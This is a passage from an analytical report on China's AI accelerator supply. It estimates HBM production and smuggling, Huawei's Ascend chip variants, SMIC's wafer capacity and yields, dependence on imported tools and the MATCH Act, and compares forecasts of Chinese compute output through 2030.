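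Morgan Stanley estimates that China will make enough HBM3E for about 800,000 accelerators in 2027, and that more than 80 percent of the AI chips China ships that year will lack it. Those 800,000 accelerators would need 3.2 million stacks at four each, which is less than any 2027 figure in the table above, or 6.4 million at eight each. Unless the bank is assuming larger accelerators, it expects CXMT to expand more slowly than SemiAnalysis does.

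### Smuggled memory

China also gets some HBM illegally. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied Chinese customers with non-working chips that had HBM attached. The US ban covers HBM sold by itself, so mounting it on a useless chip could disguise the shipment, and the buyer could then remove it.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the trade from the two distributors' monthly revenue reports. It treats each distributor's revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides that excess by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 of Huawei's newest HBM chips, before any losses in packaging. That is 7.7 million GB, worth about $115 million at the assumed price.

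This is thin evidence. A distributor's revenue can rise for lawful reasons, and the 2026 DRAM shortage was a strong one for any company selling memory. The price is also a guess. Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal amount, and at $45 per GB the same revenue would buy a third as much memory. The estimate could also be too low, because the method misses any smuggling that didn't go through CoAsia or Faraday. Patel and colleagues thought that route had closed by September 2025, because both companies' revenue had returned to normal, but warned that other routes might exist. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

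Smuggling would have to grow enormously to change China's position. Epoch AI examines a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, a flow that Epoch AI considers implausibly large. Anyone able to smuggle that much memory would also do better to smuggle finished accelerators. The smaller version of Huawei's newest HBM chip uses 96 GB of memory to deliver about half the computing power of an H100, which has 80 GB.

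### Huawei's two versions of one chip

Huawei has adapted to the shortage by putting the same logic dies into two products. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory, which China can make in quantity, while the Ascend 950DT uses the scarce HBM.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | about half an H100 | about half an H100 |
| Memory | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
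| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Volume production | early 2026 | planned for late 2026 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 output | 750,000 | 320,000 |

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own custom design. Epoch AI infers that it resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a photograph said to show the chip has memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large volumes when the 950PR went into production.

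The two versions suit different stages of running a language model. When a user submits a long document, the model first processes the whole text at once, a stage called prefill. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches from memory, so the logic dies limit its speed and the two versions should run it about equally fast.

The model then writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, a stage called decode. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights again, along with its stored notes on the conversation so far. If these total 100 GB, a 950PR could read them 16 times a second and a 950DT 40 times, however fast their logic is. A chip can serve many users with each read of the weights, but it has to read every user's notes separately, so slower memory limits how many people it can serve at a tolerable speed.

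Splitting the work between two kinds of chip is a reasonable design in its own right. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same specifications as the 950PR, and suspects that American AI companies use it for prefill. But a data centre needs both kinds of chip in proportion to its workload. With too few 950DTs, the 950PRs would sit idle after reading prompts. The imbalance is worst for models that produce long outputs, such as those that reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable both for serving leading models at scale and for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model generates huge numbers of answers.

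Patel and colleagues also forecast that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs. Huawei got past the limit mainly by designing the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. The forecast was much closer for chips with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected enough domestic memory for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI's figure is 240,000.

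A 950PR and a 950DT have the same peak speed, so each would use half an H100e of China's headroom under a compute cap counted in H100e. China could therefore fill much more of that cap than its HBM supply suggests, provided it had enough logic dies and was willing to use 950PRs. If the cap were measured by memory bandwidth instead, a 950PR would count two-fifths as much as a 950DT, and HBM supply would again limit how much headroom China could use.

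Huawei doesn't seem to plan many more chips with slower memory. Epoch AI finds no sign of it in the published specifications for Huawei's Ascend chips through 2029. That could change if the shortage lasts, although phones and servers also compete for LPDDR. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory costs climbed.

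### How fast the ramp could go

Some independent commentators expect China to reach about 150,000 HBM wafer starts a month by 2027, nearly three times what SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT at the end of that year. That many wafer starts would take more than 40 percent of the DRAM capacity Nomura estimates CXMT has today.

Reports from late 2026 give this projection little support. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Morgan Stanley reported mass production ten days later. The two reports are compatible, because a factory that started mass production in November would have shipped very little by the end of the month. Assuming Epoch AI's five-month lag, accelerators using those first wafers would appear around April 2027.

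The same lag casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. To be in a finished accelerator by December 2026, a memory wafer had to start by July, and CXMT did not begin even trial production of HBM3E until August. Either the true number is well below 240,000, or Huawei has another supplier. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. 快科技 also treats Huawei's memory as a custom design, separate from CXMT's standard HBM3E, and expects other Chinese producers to show their products in 2027. If a second production line exists, forecasts based on CXMT alone are too low. If Huawei is instead packaging smuggled or stockpiled dies under its own name, those forecasts may be about right, and the supply of those dies will not last.

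Even the fast ramp would help less in 2027 than its headline figure implies. If CXMT climbed steadily from 30,000 wafer starts a month to 150,000 over the year, about 580,000 wafers would become finished chips in 2027, half again as many as the 385,000 on SemiAnalysis's path. In 2028, the fast path would deliver more than twice as many wafers as SemiAnalysis's, even if CXMT stopped expanding after 2027. The fast ramp would therefore matter a great deal to a three-year agreement starting in 2027, but little to one reviewed after a year.

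Whether CXMT can follow the faster path depends more on via and bonding equipment than on DRAM wafers. Two early indications are the opening date of the Shanghai plant and toolmakers' sales to China. Yields after final testing matter just as much, since a factory with a 25 percent yield needs 2.4 times as many wafers as one with a 60 percent yield for the same number of stacks. Customers also have to accept the product. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing CXMT's memory in September, according to a report by The Information that 장 cites, and large orders from them would be better evidence than a bank's estimate of yield.

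Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. If the new chip follows the 950DT, each one will need several stacks of HBM. A teardown could show who made the stacks, and the number of chips Huawei ships over the following months would give the first reliable measure of how much HBM it can get without its old Korean stock.

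## Logic dies: SMIC's wafers, yield and tools

Huawei can build an Ascend 950PR without high-bandwidth memory, but every accelerator needs logic dies. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, now makes most of the country's advanced dies. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older DUV machines to make patterns finer than they can print in one exposure. This slows production and leaves more dies defective.

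### Printing fine lines with coarse light

DUV machines print with light of 193 nanometres (nm), and EUV machines with light of 13.5 nm. One DUV exposure can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nm. In SMIC's best process, called N+3, the finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Huawei phone processor to measure the wires, and inferred from the wires' widths how SMIC had made them.

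In double patterning, SMIC prints lines farther apart than the final pattern requires, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood, so the pattern repeats twice as often. Repeating the process gives quadruple patterning, which SMIC appears to use for the fins of its transistors, printing lines every 128 nm to get fins every 32 nm. The walls are continuous, so SMIC needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap.

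Each extra exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the pattern already on the wafer. A misplaced exposure can break a wire or leave two joined, so more exposures mean more dead chips. Extra exposures also take up time on the scanners, the machines that make them. If a factory's scanners can make 2 million exposures a month and each wafer needs 40, the factory can process 50,000 wafers a month. If a denser process needs 50 exposures per wafer, the same scanners can handle only 40,000 wafers.

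Ahmad and Wagner find that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than a TSMC process of the same class that uses EUV. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next step, N+4, could be 20 percent denser than N+3, but only by using quadruple patterning on more layers. In the hypothetical factory above, 20 percent more transistors on each of 20 percent fewer wafers would leave the monthly total slightly lower. N+4 could still give Huawei a faster chip, but it might do little to increase the total compute China can produce.

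### Yield and the size of a die

Defects kill dies more or less at random. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimetre on average, a die of area *A* catches *D* × *A* of them on average. The chance that it catches none, and therefore works, is

*Y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 mm² (1.37 cm²). If 70 percent of those chips work, *D* is −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies. Its counts of dies per wafer exclude those lost at the wafer's round edge.

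| Die | Area | Yield | Dies that fit on a wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| Ascend 950 die | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C die | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Close to the largest a scanner can print | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

These yields are estimates that rest on the assumed 70 percent. Large dies may do better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves other parts of the wafer clean, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. But the Ascend 950 may do worse, because SMIC makes it on N+3, which is harder to print than the older N+2 process used for the Kirin 9020.

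Few figures for SMIC's real yield are public. According to a Korean press report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, SMIC's 5 nm-class process was expected to yield about 30 percent, at a price 50 percent above TSMC's. The yield figure is hard to interpret without a die size. If 30 percent of 400 mm² dies work, the defect density *D* is 0.30, close to the value in Epoch AI's illustration. If 30 percent of phone chips work, *D* is 0.88, and only 3 percent of Ascend 950 dies would work.

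The formula helps explain why Huawei's newer chip has smaller dies. Its 2025 flagship, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm². The 950, a year newer, has two of about 400 mm² and is slower at 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. At the yields in the table, a wafer provides dies for seven 910Cs, equal to about 5 H100e, or for twenty-five 950s, equal to about 12.5 H100e, so China gets more than twice as much compute per wafer from the slower chip. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes small dies with advanced packaging as China's way to get reasonable yields at high volume.

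SMIC could also gain a lot by improving its yield. If it halved *D* to 0.13, 59 percent of Ascend 950 dies would work, and the same wafers would provide 1.7 times as many working dies.

### The dies that TSMC made

Until recently, Huawei depended much less on SMIC. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, and they call the purchase a violation of export controls. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two.

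Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped by Huawei in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those shipments needed about 2 million dies, before packaging losses. SMIC made some of them, so several hundred thousand TSMC dies may have been left at the start of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected these to run out by about June. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build this year would need 860,000 dies and could easily use up the remainder. China's accelerator output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what SMIC can make alone.

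Patel and colleagues also believe Huawei still gets network switch chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through intermediaries. If TSMC or the US government closed that route, SMIC would have to make those chips too, leaving fewer wafers for accelerators.

### How many advanced wafers China can make

Published estimates of China's advanced wafer production differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 by the end of 2026 and 80,000 by the end of 2027. They called these figures conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites sources who said that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, which in this industry normally means a month. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold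 in Two Years* (2026) dates that report to 25 February 2026. The same sources gave a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and one of them spoke of another 500,000 by 2030.

Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, while Nikkei Asia's sources seem to have meant output. Demand offers a rough check. At a 70 percent yield, 10 million phone chips a year take about 2,600 wafers a month. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 40 million chips would take more than 10,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If 35 percent of dies work and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, these would need another 4,400 wafers a month, bringing the total to about 15,000.

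With 45,000 or more wafers a month, SMIC would have had plenty left for other customers. Yet in July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. That fits Nikkei Asia's figure better than the higher one. Much lower yields could also explain the shortage, because SMIC would need more wafers to make the same number of usable dies. Either way, China would have fewer usable dies than the 2025 forecast suggested.

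SMIC's financial results are weaker evidence of its capacity to make advanced logic dies than they seem. The company ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). It then reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter. But those figures cover all its factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited the third-quarter growth to AI-related demand, including demand for power-management, memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Those chips are used alongside an accelerator and don't need an advanced process.

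Nikkei Asia's sources say that central and local governments set how much advanced wafer capacity each chip designer receives. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and others. More wafers for AI could come from phones. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC used only a small share of its capacity for Ascend dies in 2025 because small phone chips yield better and make better business sense. But China doesn't need SMIC to make phone chips, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy theirs from TSMC. At the yields in the table, the wafers for 10 million Huawei phones would provide dies for about 790,000 Ascend 950s, or nearly 400,000 H100e. Beijing could order that switch if it valued the compute more than Huawei's phone business.

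Other factories are slowly joining SMIC in making advanced chips. Ahmad and Wagner say the government told SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, and that it is doing so. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei's own factories are harder to judge. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports that its factories could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Both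 could matter a great deal by 2028, but neither looked likely to outproduce SMIC in 2026.

New capacity also takes time to add compute. Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer. If a logic wafer takes about as long, the chips that arrive during a three-year agreement come from wafers started between five months before it begins and five months before it ends. A factory that opens in the last six months of the agreement would therefore add almost nothing to reachable headroom.

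### When logic becomes the limit

For accelerators without HBM, such as the 950PR, logic can be the limit from the start, provided China has enough ordinary memory. For accelerators with HBM, the answer depends on SMIC's capacity and yield, the two numbers outsiders know least about. The next table shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC's wafers could support a year if half the wafers went to AI dies, ignoring packaging losses.

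| Advanced wafers a month | 15% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei Asia, early 2026) | 1.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.3 million |
| 60,000 (Patel and colleagues, end of 2026) | 3.9 million | 9.0 million | 12.9 million |
| 100,000 (China's reported target) | 6.4 million | 15.0 million | 21.5 million |

Under the forecasts in the previous section, CXMT could make enough HBM in 2027 for 1.2 to 2.9 million such chips, at four stacks each. In most of the table, memory runs out long before logic does. Logic could be the limit in 2027 only if capacity has stayed near 20,000 wafers a month and yields are poor. In 2028, when CXMT could supply enough HBM for 2.3 to 5.5 million chips, that capacity might well be the limit even with a 35 percent yield. At 60,000 wafers a month or more, SMIC could probably make enough logic dies to use all of CXMT's HBM through 2028 if Huawei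 kept making the same chip.

Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. According to Epoch AI, the 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 will probably use N+4, which is only about 20 percent denser. Most of the fourfold gain therefore has to come from more silicon in each package. Without better circuit design or faster clocks, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as a 950, and the number of accelerators in each row of the table would shrink accordingly.

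Epoch AI thinks the bottleneck could move from memory to SMIC's wafers. Huawei can stretch scarce HBM by pairing more processing power with each gigabyte, but doing so uses more logic. Epoch AI's forecasts assume that memory remains the limit through 2028, and it warns that they are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

Compute per wafer is the useful figure for filling a compute cap. Every thousand wafers a month that SMIC allocates to Ascend 950 dies adds about 150,000 H100e a year at a 35 percent yield, or about 64,000 at 15 percent. Bigger packages wouldn't change those numbers much, because a chip with twice the silicon uses twice the wafer area. Until the end of the decade, China can raise its logic output mainly by running more wafers or scrapping fewer dies.

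### Imported tools and the people who fix them

Running more wafers takes more scanners, and the best ones in China's factories come from ASML. Asia Times reports that by January 2024 the Dutch government had revoked licences to ship ASML's newer DUV models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to China. The older NXT:1980 series can print 14 to 16 nm chips in a single exposure, and 7 to 10 nm chips with multiple patterning. Patel and colleagues say that China can still buy these older machines, even for some of SMIC's factories, and that the machines may go beyond 7 nm if someone subsidises the slow output and low yields.

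China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, which was 39 percent of the main toolmakers' global revenue, according to House Select Committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Some of that was stockpiling. Patel and colleagues describe a regular pattern in which Washington announces a control, Japan and the Netherlands match it six months later or never, and Chinese buyers place rush orders in the meantime. Because of those purchases, a new ban would take a while to slow China's expansion.

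But a stockpile doesn't cover servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. US toolmakers aren't allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still do. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing.

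ChinaTalk doubts it would be that abrupt. Most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese and would still be in China if ASML left. Parts are a bigger problem. A scanner's laser wears out, and the usual replacements come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and a grey market already sells copies of many other parts.

Poor calibration would probably hurt factories well before their machines stopped. Multiple patterning is especially vulnerable because it requires aligning so many exposures. If worse alignment raised *D* from 0.26 to 0.35, the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 35 to 25 percent, and SMIC would lose almost a third of its Ascend output with all its machines still running. The yield of a phone chip would fall only from 70 to 62 percent.

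China's own toolmakers could fill some of the gaps. ChinaTalk judges their machines for etching and for deposition, which lays down thin films of material, to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and too few to replace the imported ones quickly. China is much weaker in lithography. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese equipment had made meaningful progress except in lithography. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to produce results only after 2030. If China lost the use of its ASML machines before then, ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking there could stop for some years.

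### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to testing this dependence with the MATCH Act, which would press allies and write many of the existing US tool controls into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner, its House sponsor, says it would ban sales of "chokepoint" tools to any site in China, even for making older chips. His office's summary, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, includes DUV immersion scanners, which SMIC uses for its finest layers, among those tools. The bill also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC, and would tighten restrictions on all their factories. Senator Pete Ricketts, the Senate sponsor, says these companies would lose foreign servicing and technical support as well as machines (Ricketts's office, 2026).

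Allies would have 150 days to match the US rules, after which Washington would claim jurisdiction over their companies' tools on the ground that the tools contain American technology. European governments object strongly. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls by consultation. The article also cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

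The bill has a good chance of passing soon. In July its supporters got it into the Senate's annual defence bill along with two other chip measures, despite what a report posted by Banks's office (2026) called significant opposition from the technology industry. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the president signs this one in late December with the MATCH Act intact, the allies' 150 days will end in late May 2027.

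Those five months would give Chinese factories time to order more machines and parts, much as Chinese buyers rushed to get Samsung's memory before the HBM ban took effect in 2024. The rush would probably be smaller, though, because ASML can't build scanners as quickly as Samsung sold off its stock.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The bill doesn't make clear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep shipping lasers, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little beyond the minimum. Loose enforcement would mostly slow China's growth towards 100,000 wafers a month, while strict enforcement could also reduce what SMIC makes today. Once the controls were law, easing them as part of an agreement would require Congress to act.

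### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limits with a design it calls LogicFolding, which would split a processor's circuits between two or more logic dies bonded face to face. Copper pads on the dies join directly, without solder, which allows far more connections than the bumps in an HBM stack. A signal that would have crossed the chip on a long wire can instead take a short path to another layer, which lets the chip run faster or use less power.

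Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that folding part of its 2026 Kirin chip raised density by 54 percent. It also reports 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured these two gains at different settings, so the chip can't have both at once. Phone chips are easier to learn on because they are small and draw perhaps 10 watts. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, and the heat from a buried layer is hard to remove. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. By 2031 it wants its stacked 5 nm-class dies to match the density of a 1.4 nm process.

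Ahmad and Wagner caution that Huawei counts transistors per area of the finished package, which makes any stacked chip look dense. Using the same method, they calculate that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 is denser than Huawei's target for 2031. The layers in Huawei's stack are no denser than before, and a two-layer chip uses twice the silicon. LogicFolding can therefore make a better chip, but it doesn't get more transistors out of each SMIC wafer.

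Stacking could even waste silicon. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't pair good dies with good dies, and a stack works only if both layers do. At the 35 percent yield used above for a 400 mm² die, about 12 percent of two-layer stacks would work. Two wafers would provide 18 good stacks, containing 36 dies, while the same wafers left unbonded would provide 100 good dies. Bonding dies one by one after testing them would avoid most of that loss, but it is slower.

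China can get the equipment to try this kind of bonding. Epoch AI finds that most of the tools for it fall outside US controls. Besi, the Dutch market leader in machines that bond single dies, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, a three-year agreement that began in 2027 would end at about the time the first folded Ascend chips went on sale.

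## Forecasts of China's accelerator output

An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many China can finish. A forecaster estimates the supply of each part, takes the smallest and multiplies by the speed of the chip:

- packages = the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ dies per package), (working HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and packaging capacity, minus the packages that fail
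- compute = packages × H100e per package

Suppose that in 2027 SMIC makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, uses half of them for AI chips, and 35 percent of the dies work. SMIC would then make enough dies for 3 million Ascend 950s. If CXMT's overall HBM yield were 25 percent, China would have enough HBM stacks for only 1.2 million. If a fifth of those chips then failed in packaging, China would finish 960,000, equivalent to about 485,000 H100s. The leftover dies could still go into chips with slower memory, like the Ascend 950PR.

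Few forecasters give a figure for China's packaging capacity. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. But later Ascend chips will need bigger packages, which fail more often, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed public one, and it adds up the chips Huawei can complete with each kind of memory. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's, and the H100e figures are based on the chips' peak speeds.

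| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | old Korean HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nearly two-fifths of that compute depends on Korean memory that Huawei will probably have used up by the end of the year. Chips with Chinese memory provide about 500,000 H100e, which is a better starting point for forecasting 2027 output than the total.

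Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By its estimates, Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4 percent as much total compute. That figure rises to only 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

Epoch AI points out that its figure of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match is partly circular, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

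Shipments so far suggest that Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is too high. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). It would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60 percent more than in the first, to reach 1.5 million.

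The 950DT is unlikely to supply much of that increase. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that customers were still testing it and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a transcript on the Chinese news site ifeng. Without 950DTs, Epoch AI's total falls to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e. The chip count is then close to the 1.14 million Huawei would ship if it repeated its first half.

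Huawei's expected revenue also fits 1.2 million chips better than 1.5 million, although the company may book some sales in 2027. It expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At the start of the year a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan, or roughly $8,500, so 750,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 750,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would then have to sell for about $7,500 each, even though they have better memory and Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs around $20,000.

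### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were mostly far too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. In December the Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 Ascend 910Cs as its main case and 800,000 as an aggressive case, which it described as double the highest public estimates.

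The aggressive case was about right. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would produce 805,000 chips that year, and Epoch AI now estimates that it produced 800,000. IDC counts more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of 2025, so Huawei alone passed the Commerce Department's figure for all of China in about six months.

Stockpiles explain much of the error in forecasts of 2025 output. Estimates based on what SMIC and Chinese memory makers could produce that year would have been too low, because Huawei was using stockpiled dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Both stockpiles are nearly gone, so extending the 2025 total forward risks overestimating future output.

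Some confusion also comes from mixing counts of dies with counts of finished chips. The Council attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 1.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. SemiAnalysis's September study gives almost the same range, 250,000 to 300,000, for the chips that Chinese memory could support in 2026, so someone may have mixed up the two years.

Company targets are also hard to interpret. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report republished as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, but outside analysts count more than 600,000. The gap might arise because each 910C contains two dies, so a count of dies would be twice a count of packages. ComSoc Techblog quotes Bloomberg's sources as saying that the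 targets included dies already in Huawei's inventory and relied on the company's own yield estimates. The targets were therefore not forecasts of what Chinese factories would make.

Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Each of these supernodes links 384 chips so closely that they work like one computer. Huawei had therefore delivered at least 384,000 910Cs by September 2026, which rules out the lowest estimates and fits all the others.

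### Cambricon, Alibaba and the other makers

IDC's shares for the first half of 2026 imply a Chinese market of about 2 million accelerators. The table converts the shares into approximate numbers of chips.

| Maker | Share of shipments | Chips, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
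| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The four smaller Chinese makers named here shipped two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much slower. T-Head's 140,000 chips would equal only 21,000 H100e if they matched the average speed of the chips it had sold by the end of 2025. Its newer chips may be faster, but even at twice that speed, the 140,000 would add only about an eighth as much computing power as Huawei's chips.

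Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI compute, so its forecast of 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 implies about 1.1 million for the whole country. Using the lower figure of 720,000 for Huawei and the same 220,000 for other Chinese producers, the total would be about 940,000.

TrendForce's market-share forecast has held up better than the forecasts of Huawei's volume. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce projected in December 2025 that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The five Chinese companies in the table have a combined share of 47 percent, and some of the "others" are also Chinese. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier.

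Xu said in September that, based on the data Huawei could collect, the Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. IDC's figures for the first half don't support that, at least by number of chips. Either company could be ahead in compute, because IDC's totals combine Nvidia chips whose speeds differ by more than a factor of six.

### From 2027 to 2030

Forecasts for later years cover different sets of chips, so they appear to disagree widely. The next table gives them all in H100e, with the Council's figures converted from its chip counts.

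| Forecast | Chips included | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, main case | all Huawei | 650,000 | 1 million | | |
| Council, aggressive case | all Huawei | 1.3 million | 2 million | | |
| Epoch AI | all Huawei | 880,000 | | | |
| Epoch AI | Huawei with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | | just under 1 million | 12–18 million |

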